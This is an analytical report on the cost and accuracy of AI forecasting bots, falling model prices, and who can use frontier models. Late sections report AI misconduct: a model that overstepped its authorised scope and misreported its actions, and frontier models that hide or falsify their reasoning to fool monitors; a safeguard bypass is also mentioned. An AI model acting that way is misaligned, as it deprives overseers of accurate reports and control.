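After each tournament, Metaculus asks bot makers how they built their bots and compares the answers with the results. In the spring 2026 survey, it calculated correlations for the 42 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and here +1 would mean that the bots ranked in the same order by spending as by accuracy. The table compares these figures with the fall 2025 survey, which 29 prize winners and 10 other bot makers answered.

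| What makers put in | Correlation with score, spring 2026 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | +0.17 (p = 0.300) | About $1.40 for the top 15 winners, $0.50 for the bottom half |
| Calls to a model per question | +0.20 (p = 0.209) | About 28 for winners, 7 for the rest |
| Hours of development | +0.32 (p = 0.039) | Correlation of +0.08 |
| Number of research sources | +0.19 (p = 0.230) | Correlation of +0.42 |
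| Team size | +0.02 (p = 0.882) | Not given |

Spending more is associated with slightly better forecasts in both seasons, but the link is weak. Even the figure for development hours is less reliable than it looks, because Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. Four did, including development hours, but none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

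The survey is also too small to show that money does not matter. With 39 answers on cost, the measured correlation of 0.17 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.15 to +0.46, so a moderate benefit is quite possible. Makers estimated their own costs, some probably carelessly. Those who take the contest seriously may spend more and also check their bots' work more often, so the checking could explain any better forecasts.

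The sums are modest. The watchdog with 200 draft laws to follow each week would pay about $5,200 a year at 50 cents a question and $14,560 at $1.40. These are the costs of running a bot, not the retail prices that a company like FutureSearch charges. The difference is a nuisance for a charity with three employees, but much less than a fourth employee's salary.

People without a company behind them have often done well. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that, leaving aside its own bots, the top three bot makers were students or hobbyists, just ahead of the start-ups. The winner, who entered as Panshul42, published the bot's code. Companies were stronger in spring 2026, when two bots from the start-up Preseen and one each from the start-up Mantic and the firm Cassi took second, fourth, fifth and sixth places between them. The best open-source bot came 11th out of 173. The winner,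 GreeneiBot2, was not open-source, but its maker described a system built from news searches and models that anyone can buy.

Spending more made a clear difference in one case. Metaculus runs its own bots, which all have the same short instructions but each use a different model. In the second quarter of 2025, the one that used OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96 bots, although it did only one round of news searching before making five forecasts and combining them. Most other entrants avoided o3 because of its cost, and few asked for it even when Metaculus offered to pay for model use. Paying for the best model therefore helped more than most entrants' engineering, but paying for it to think longer didn't help, since o3 on its "high" setting did worse than ordinary o3.

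Later surveys show this effect less clearly because most of the bot makers who respond now use a frontier model. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 who answered did so (Metaculus, 2026), leaving few other bots for comparison. The strongest correlation in the spring was still with model choice, at +0.42 for making the final forecast with GPT-5.4. Anyone with an account could buy access to GPT-5.4, and the next section covers how fast such models get cheaper.

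### How money becomes accuracy

The surveys compare different people's bots, which differ in many ways at once. Alur and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, called an ablation, in which they changed one part of their system at a time and measured how the accuracy changed. All fourteen authors work at Bridgewater AIA Labs in New York, part of the investment firm, so this is a rich organisation's own account of what its spending achieved. The main tests used 498 questions from ForecastBench.

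| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three searches, all written in advance | 0.1174 |
| The agent picks each search after reading the last | 0.1140 |
| One run, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs plus a supervisor agent that checks disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with probabilities moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters, for comparison | 0.1110 |

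Because the questions were about past events, the system might have found the answers online. The team estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecast on every heavily affected question with 50%, the score worsened by only 0.0007.

Search made the most difference. A model's knowledge ends when its training does, so it needs the news to make useful forecasts about next month. On 64 live markets that closed during the study, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%. Search quality also mattered. With the weaker of two search providers, three searches written in advance scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search at all. Letting the agent follow up on what it finds takes more model calls, and it is one of the better uses of them. Paying for more providers may also help, although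 the correlation between research sources and score was much lower in spring 2026 than in the fall, and Metaculus found no single provider reliably better than the others.

Averaging several runs helps when their forecasts differ. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the runs, minus the average squared distance of the runs from their mean. Suppose two runs give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The 0.01 reduction is the squared distance of each run from 0.7. If both runs had given 0.7, paying for the second would not have improved the forecast.

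Each additional run improves the forecast less. If the runs differ only through independent random noise, averaging ten of them removes nine-tenths of the error that the noise causes. In the Bridgewater tests, ten runs improved the score by 0.0042, so noise was worsening a single run's score by about 0.0047. Ten more runs would double the cost and improve the score by roughly 0.0002. Even a thousand runs could not beat the ten-run score by more than 0.0005. The team found much the same pattern on its market questions, where the score improved sharply from one run to five and only slightly from five to fifteen.

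Averaging more runs cannot correct a mistake that every run makes, such as misreading the question or trusting the same wrong article. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether combining different models helps. It comes from Mantic, the forecasting company whose bot came fourth in the spring tournament. The team took 113 questions and five models, including one that Mantic had trained further on forecasting questions, and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models with at most three from each. The best mix used four of the five models. Removing Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only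 the third most accurate model by itself, but it improved the mix because its mistakes differed from those of the other models.

This is good news for small organisations, because subscribing to a second or third model is much cheaper than running the best one hundreds of times. The size of the gain is uncertain, though. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mix of models on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which biases its score upward, and they ignored price differences between the models. In the spring survey, bots that combined several models did no better than other bots.

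Adding weaker forecasters to a team eventually makes its forecasts worse, because they pull the median towards their own mistakes. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse, until results levelled off at about fifty bots. In the summer, teams of thirty or more again did worse than the top ten, and the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An organisation with a large budget therefore still has to know which forecasts to trust, though these results do not mean that running more copies of a good system would harm its forecasts.

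The Bridgewater system's last step moves its probabilities away from 50%. This costs almost nothing and improved the score by at least as much as averaging ten runs did. Metaculus tried a similar correction on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 and improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

In the spring 2026 survey, bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100% scored somewhat lower than the others (a correlation of −0.30, with a p-value of 0.055), which is a reason for caution about copying the technique. Bots that averaged several forecasts also scored slightly lower, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Chance could explain both results. Averaging is now normal practice, so the bots that skip it may be unusual in other ways. Newer models may also make less cautious forecasts than o3, the model in Bridgewater's tests, so a correction designed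 for o3 could push their forecasts too far. The controlled experiments are better evidence of how a step affects a given system, but their results may not hold for newer systems.

This evidence suggests that adding a good search, going from one run to about five, and replacing an old model with a current one are all worthwhile. Together they cost a dollar or two per question at 2025 prices. Spending more on the same things beyond that improves forecasts very little.

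### Nine months for a good scaffold

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points a question on the peer score, which measures accuracy relative to the other entrants. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out. At that rate, a gain of 8 points, the middle of the range, would take about nine months.

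The ends of the range give about five and a half months and about twelve, so "six months to a year" would be a fairer summary. Even that may be too long, because the five best bots in any tournament are partly the luckiest ones, and the measured gap includes their luck. The score also depends on who else enters, so a point in one contest is not quite the same as a point in another. And models improve in jumps, when companies release new ones, rather than by a steady 0.9 points each month.

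Alexander's estimate of a six-month gap between general chatbots and specialised systems is close to the lower end. An organisation without a scaffold could wait for the next models, but people with scaffolds will have those models too. Waiting closes the gap only if scaffolds stop improving forecasts, as people who believe in the bitter lesson expect.

So far, scaffolds have clearly not become useless. Metaculus's best plain bot came first in the first quarter of 2025, second in the next quarter, and tenth that fall. In spring 2026, none of its 65 plain bots reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. Some of this decline has causes other than rivals' scaffolds. There were nearly twice as many bots in spring 2026 as in the second quarter of 2025, and Metaculus leaves its own bots unchanged through a season while other entrants can switch to newer models. Its best plain bot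 used GPT-5.1 in a tournament where some rivals had moved to GPT-5.4.

Building a scaffold takes more time than money. The makers of the top ten bots in fall 2025 reported spending anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, and time did not predict rank. But there seems to be a minimum. Most makers who won nothing had put in very little time, while everyone who reported at least 80 hours won some money. Eighty hours is two weeks of a competent programmer's time, which many charities could manage if they have a programmer. Avoiding simple mistakes also matters a great deal. The maker of the best open-source bot lost 80 points on one question by getting the units wrong, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

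### What the public contests leave out

The evidence that extra spending eventually does little to improve forecasts comes from people who spent cents or a few dollars per question. Nobody has published a test of spending $1,000 per question. The arithmetic of averaging suggests that a thousand runs of the same system would be a waste. But an organisation with that much money would more likely spend it on information that other people lack or on training a better model, and the tournaments provide little evidence about either.

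The questions also cover short periods. Nearly all the Metaculus tournament questions settle within months, and ForecastBench cannot score its questions about distant years until those years arrive. We therefore don't know whether extra spending would improve an answer to Alexander's question about colds in 2040. It might help more than in the tournaments, because long-range questions leave more for research to find, or it might help less, if most of what will decide the answer has not happened yet.

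The strongest commercial systems also do not always take full part in public contests. In spring 2026, FutureSearch's bot forecast only 51 of Metaculus's 297 questions and finished 41st, because Metaculus ranks by total points. Its average score would have put it in the top five, though that may have been luck on so few questions. In July, three submissions from Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary table, using a private design and some models that the company trains itself. A company that can profit by trading on its forecasts, such as the Kalshi founder's company, has good reason not to show its best system publicly at all.

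Very rich developers have not stood out on the public leaderboards they have entered. On ForecastBench in July, xAI and Google DeepMind ranked below Cassi, despite having far more computing power than any forecasting start-up. The margins were small enough to be due to chance, and neither company had to submit its best forecaster, so public leaderboards show only the minimum that money can achieve.

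## Is good reasoning getting cheaper for the buyer?

A dollar or two per question already buys most of the accuracy that public forecasting contests can measure, so a small organisation's prospects depend partly on what a dollar will buy next year. Estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given score on a given test falls 13-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A $10 job would cost 77 cents a year later at the first rate and $6 at the second.

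Both figures can be right, because the 13-fold fall applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while the 40% fall measures list prices across the whole market.

### The cheapest way to a fixed score

The 13-fold estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study written for and published by the research group Epoch AI. The study uses five tests of maths, science and games of skill such as chess. For each test, the team looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores at different dates over three years.

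In January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall in price by Roodman and Bye's calculation. The price of a given level of performance fell 7 to 10-fold a year on games and 16 to 19-fold a year on maths.

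The price of a given score also falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, a small organisation gains most by waiting a few months after a new model comes out, and less from each further year of waiting.

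Other estimates also show prices falling quickly. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's analysis of measured costs per task, puts the price of a given level of ability at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier. An older Epoch AI estimate found price drops of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, but it used the price per token and so ignored how many tokens a model needs for each answer.

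Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes several causes of falling costs. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation). Newer chips do the same calculation for less money, and better software uses them more efficiently. Newer models also use fewer tokens to reason. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share.

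### The price list of the whole market

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted a price index like those governments use to measure inflation. The usual method tracks each product's own price from month to month, which works badly for AI. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens in January, and in June its maker releases a much better one at the same price. Customers now get more for their money, but the index does not change. By this method, AI prices fell by only 7% a year.

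To fix this, Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 AI models, mostly from archived web pages, and 4,605 scores on standard tests. A statistical model combined each AI model's scores into one measure of capability, adjusting for differences in test difficulty. A regression then estimated how much more buyers pay for a more capable model and how much prices changed each month for models of equal capability. Economists have long used this method, called a hedonic index, to track computer prices.

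All of the gain to buyers came from better models at similar prices. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms. But those models became much more capable, and at the going rate for capability that improvement was worth a price fall of 0.58 a year. The net fall is 0.51, so prices adjusted for capability end each year at e^−0.51, or about 60%, of where they started.

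Half of the fall in the index came in February and September 2025, when it added cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though the estimate for those months is imprecise. Zhu warns against using the rate of decline to predict later prices.

An earlier version of the paper gave a faster fall, 0.73 a year, and concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use so many tokens. Zhu has since withdrawn the claim about tasks. The paper had used a single measurement of tokens per task, from summer 2026, for every earlier month, so it could not show whether token use had changed. The faster rate depended on August 2026, the only month with prices from a different kind of source.

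### What contaminated tests do to the estimate

A model trained on a test's questions will score higher than its ability warrants. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten tests that link older models to newer ones. Nine could be checked, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Training on the questions would produce that pattern, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

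Leaving out the six suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall in prices. In Zhu's main method, the annual rate of decline went from 0.51 to 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. In a simpler method, which treats each capability score as exact, it went from 0.89 to 0.38, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The index depends on how far apart the models score, and that can change even when their order doesn't. Without the six tests, buyers appear to pay only about half as much extra for a given improvement in capability, so the same improvement counts as a smaller price cut.

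The Epoch study could have a related problem. A small, cheap model that has effectively memorised part of an exam could score 75% for a fraction of a cent and still do badly on new questions. Epoch AI acknowledged in February 2026 that distilled models do disproportionately well on standard tests and seem more brittle elsewhere. It then estimated the fall in price at very roughly 5 to 10-fold a year, which may be a safer figure for a buyer with unfamiliar questions.

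### Why the two estimates are so far apart

| Measure | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | About 30-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a set score, per question | 13-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | List price per token, across the market | About 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, same models over time | Each model's own list price per token | 7% |

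Much of the gap probably comes from measuring price per token rather than per answer. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 used about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini, but Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell only threefold. Each token must therefore have cost nearly three times as much, so a per-token price index would have risen even though the customer paid a third as much to get the maths done.

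Choosing the cheapest model seems to explain less. When Zhu tracked only the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, it fell 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. The cost of a completed task would be the direct comparison, but the paper has it for only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's series, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

The fall also looks steeper when the index gives more weight to the models that people use most. Zhu had usage records for 56 models in 2025. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 a year in logarithms, or about 7-fold, when every model counted equally, and by 3.07, or about 21-fold, when models were weighted by use. An index of the individual models' own prices rose slightly. These data cover only one year and one marketplace, but they would fit with customers moving to newer models that offered more for the money.

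Business spending records show the same trend. Fortune (2026) reported in September that US companies using Ramp, a corporate payments platform, were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. List prices barely moved in that period, but companies had been switching to cheaper models, and frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

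A small organisation can do this too if it keeps checking which models are on sale. A charity that builds its forecasting tool around one model and never replaces it would get roughly the 7% fall, because the price of a given model hardly changes. Many big customers also negotiate private discounts, an advantage that neither study measures because both rely on public information.

### The cost of the best available work

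The newest AI abilities can be expensive even as older ones get cheaper. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that AI agents may be getting more expensive per hour of work as they take on longer jobs.

Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled human two hours. METR also published a chart of how the horizon grows with the budget for each task. For each model, the horizon grows in proportion to the budget up to a point, and then the curve flattens.

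Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost, which Ord compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest point but $13 an hour once its curve had nearly flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at best and $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, half of which it failed. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that the best agents may be impractically expensive when they first appear, and that real use will lag further and further behind the headlines.

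Ord called this moderate evidence, noting that it covered only a few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older, expensive model. The cost estimates for those two might therefore be several times too high.

A 2026 reply re-examined METR's records of individual attempts and found no rise in cost relative to human labour. On tasks near the limit of their ability, successive frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. The figures differ because a budget is a maximum, and most tasks cost far less. The budget has to be high only so that the model can finish a few much longer tasks, and those successes raise its average horizon. Dividing the budget by the horizon therefore treats a job of an hour and a half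 as if it cost as much as a four-hour job.

The reply is more convincing about the typical cost because it uses the amount spent running the models on each task. But its main figures leave out failed attempts, which buyers also pay for. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, 3% becomes 6%, and someone still has to find the wrong answers.

Even if an agent always cost 3% as much as a human, longer tasks would still cost more. If a human costs $120 an hour, the agent would cost $3.60 an hour, so a two-hour job would cost $7.20 and a 40-hour investigation $144. An organisation that gives agents longer tasks will pay more for the same number of tasks, and one with a fixed budget will get fewer tasks done.

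All of these figures are for newly released models. Epoch AI points out that Ord included only models that were the best available at release, so the comparison could not show how quickly the same work becomes cheap. If the first AI able to copy a complicated economic model's web interface costs $50,000 to run, a tenfold annual fall would cut the cost of the job to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. On this evidence, the main disadvantage for a small organisation is having to wait for prices to fall.

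### How long the wait is

Suppose a rival gets better answers by spending R times as much per question as a small organisation. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of f each year, the small organisation can afford the rival's present performance after ln(R)/ln(f) years. If the rival spends 1,000 times as much and prices fall 13-fold a year, the wait is 6.91 divided by 2.56, or 2.7 years. With Zhu's index, the divisor is 0.51 and the wait is 13.5 years.

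| The rival spends per question | Prices fall 13-fold a year | Prices fall fast at first, then slower | Prices fall at Zhu's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 times as much | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 9.0 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 13.5 years |

The rate in the third column starts at Roodman and Bye's figure for brand-new performance, 75-fold a year, slows steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, and then stays there. If the rival's performance is two years old, only the slower rate applies, and a 1,000-fold gap takes about 4.5 years to close.

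The last column is probably too pessimistic for an organisation willing to switch models, because it uses the price of tokens across the whole market. The column's estimates are also very uncertain. Zhu's range of 0.34 to 0.89 gives about 8 to 20 years for a 1,000-fold gap, and the discarded rate of 0.73 would give 9.5 years.

The faster columns may be too optimistic for forecasting. They are based on a forecast of given accuracy getting cheaper as quickly as a correct answer in maths, science or chess, which none of the studies tested. They also depend on the rival's lead coming only from paying for more computation. If it comes from private data, or from a model that its owner will not sell, cheaper tokens won't remove it. And a 1,000-fold difference in spending may not improve accuracy much, since the tournament evidence suggests that returns shrink quickly after a few dollars a question.

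The rival will also have better tools by then. If it keeps spending 1,000 times as much and prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the small organisation will always be 2.7 years behind. How much that matters depends on how fast forecasts are improving. The best bots went from far behind Metaculus's Pros to roughly level with them in little more than a year, so a 2.7-year lag would recently have been a severe handicap. If accuracy is close to its limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor have argued for political forecasts, the same lag will soon matter very little.

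### What a fixed budget buys

A regulator or charity might have $20,000 a year to spend on forecasts. The leading bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament cost their makers about $1.40 a question to run, and Alexander paid $8 for the forecast about colds.

| Forecasts for $20,000 | At $1.40 each | At $8 each |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 14,300 | 2,500 |
| In a year, if prices fall 13-fold | 185,700 | 32,500 |
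| In a year, if prices fall 40% | 23,800 | 4,160 |

At $1.40 a forecast, the organisation could forecast the fate of 200 draft laws every week and have over $5,000 left. At $8, it could forecast only 48 of them weekly, or all 200 once a month. The price would take about eight months to fall from $8 to $1.40 at the 13-fold annual rate, and 3.4 years at the 40% annual rate.

But the $8 is a retail price, and the seller does not have to pass on its savings. Some costs, such as access to news databases, may also barely fall. Suppose 40 cents of the $1.40 goes on search and the rest on the model. If the model became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall to about 48 cents, roughly a third of what it was.

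Richer organisations will benefit from the same price cuts, and they can also raise their budgets. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, attributed this to Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper. Companies were running more agents instead of saving the money. If prices fall 13-fold, a charity on a fixed budget can buy 13 times as many forecasts, and a company that doubles its budget can buy 26 times as many. The charity is better off than before, but the number of forecasts it can buy relative to the company has halved.

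In August, the top 1% of spenders on Ramp cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%, according to Fortune.

The charity would soon run out of people to read its forecasts anyway. At five minutes each, reading the 14,300 it can afford today would take about 1,190 hours, most of one person's working year, and reading 185,700 would take nine people a year. It would do better to spend part of the saving on a stronger model, or a second model that makes different mistakes, for the few questions that could change its plans.

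## Who may use the strongest models, and when

The strongest models of late 2026 are not on sale, so a charity cannot spend its savings on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models, a research version of Claude that no university could have bought, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

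### How far behind each group is

A developer's own staff get a new model first. Testers and partners that the developer or a government approves come next, then paying customers, and then people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

| Who can use the model | Example | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The research version of Claude | None |
| Approved testers and partners | Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch | Unknown, but weeks ahead of customers |
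| Paying customers | GPT-5.4, which many forecasting bots used this spring | Unknown number of months behind the staff |
| Anyone with suitable computers | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI | Roughly 6 to 12 months behind the best public models |

The gap between staff and customers matters most for oversight, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Mills does not give its length in months. The gap also changes each time a company releases a model or holds one back, and both companies held models back this autumn.

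Alexander estimated that ordinary chatbots lag six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and expected the chatbots to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. Most of the specialised systems run on models that anyone can buy, so the lag roughly reflects the lack of a good scaffold rather than the lack of a stronger model. A lab employee could put the same kind of scaffold around an internal model and be further ahead still.

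The most recent figure for how far open-weight models lag comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to their lag too. Amodei was arguing that a six-week delay is a big sacrifice, and a short lead makes it look bigger. The real lag could be longer on unfamiliar work, because models trained to imitate others tend to do better on standard tests than elsewhere. One commenter on the post guesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have made such imitation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result.

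A charity may want a model that runs on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, including the GPQA science exam. That estimate is at least a year old. It also compares open models with the best ones that outsiders could test, so any lead the labs' internal models have would add to the gap. If the internal models were three months ahead of the public ones, a charity using an open model a year behind the public frontier would be 15 months behind the labs.

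A year's delay in access to the strongest models will matter less in forecasting if accuracy is close to its limit. It probably matters more in work where models are still improving quickly, such as mathematics or finding flaws in software.

### What the companies held back this autumn

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex from October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain. One test was about staying within the scope the user had authorised, and the other was about reporting what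 it had done. An agent told to read a company's public filings would fail both if it also logged in to a private database and left the login out of its summary.

Outsiders may not have lost much here. A watchdog depends on a research agent's own account of which sources it read, so a more capable agent that misreports its work could be a worse tool than the old one. The wait was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

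Anthropic's case is more complicated, because Amodei announced several decisions at once on 30 November and some headlines treated them as a single six-week pause. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, which limited what its own staff could do with it during further testing. The six weeks are the minimum delay to the next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, which Anthropic has moved from November to January.

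If Anthropic slows down, the gap between the lab and everyone else may widen, narrow or stay the same, depending on which step it delays. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, its staff start using it at once, and customers get it in April. Customers are three months behind. If the lab delays the release by two months, they are five months behind. If it keeps its staff off the model for two months and still releases it in April, they are one month behind. If it starts training two months late, all the dates move by two months and the gap stays at three.

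Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him describing the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. He wants lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The wait matters for the concentration view, whose loop depends on using today's best tool to build tomorrow's. Fourteen days barely slows that loop, while 90 days would use up most of a lead of a few months, but only if every leading company had to observe the wait.

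Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on the next stage of their training anyway. Someone replied that using such a public statement as cover would invite a whistleblower. But some of the changes would be hard to fake. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

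### The argument over keeping models inside

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Mills's sources say the newest models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

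The case for holding a model back is that a release reaches criminals and hostile states as well as charities. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. Building and testing safeguards takes time, and a company loses that time if it releases a model before its filters are ready.

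But keeping a model internal doesn't make it harmless, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Internal-only use would also make the company harder to oversee. Suppose a regulator has to judge a 300-page document in which a company argues that its next model is safe. The company's staff wrote it with an internal model, which found the weak points and suggested how to defend them. The regulator checks it with a public model that is some months behind and misses a subtle flaw. If the regulator had the company's model, it could at least use that model to attack the argument. Even that might fail if the model has blind spots about itself or deceives its monitors, as some models do.

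A general release would help the regulator, but also everyone else. The severity of this trade-off depends largely on how long the strongest models keep their lead. Epoch AI concluded that new frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. If so, holding a model back gives defenders some months to prepare but leaves watchdogs behind for about as long.

Withholding could also lengthen the lag. Developers of cheaper models learn partly by imitating the answers of stronger ones, and they cannot imitate a model that nobody outside the lab can query. If labs kept their best models internal for years, dangerous abilities would probably spread more slowly, but so would the abilities that regulators need. A policy of never releasing frontier models would therefore be a much bigger change than a pause of a few months, and one company would find it hard to keep up alone.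 Amodei thinks a halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

Some of Mills's sources suggest a compromise in which frontier models stay inside the companies and outsiders use them through products for particular fields, such as business software, science and mathematics. This would suit forecasting well, because answering a question about a road charge or a draft law doesn't require hacking skills. A lab could run a forecasting service on an internal model and refuse all other requests. However, the lab would see every question, which is awkward for an organisation investigating that lab, and it would decide which subjects the service covered.

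Public models already restrict their users, though more mildly. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too broad. An organisation that studies cyberattacks might pay for such a model and find that it refuses to help with this work.

### Who gets selected access

Companies and governments can also limit a model to a few chosen users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it did so.

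The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also said that no model was likely to have perfect protection against such techniques.

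Two weeks later Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) called them firms, while The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported more than 100 companies and institutions. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day.

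The terms favour some kinds of organisation over others. A European regulator could not get on a list of US organisations, however careful it was. An American watchdog might qualify, but it would have to ask for approval from the government and the company it may want to criticise. A government's security powers don't automatically help its ordinary regulators, because an official who can block a model on national security grounds works in a different office, with different tools, from one who checks factory emissions.

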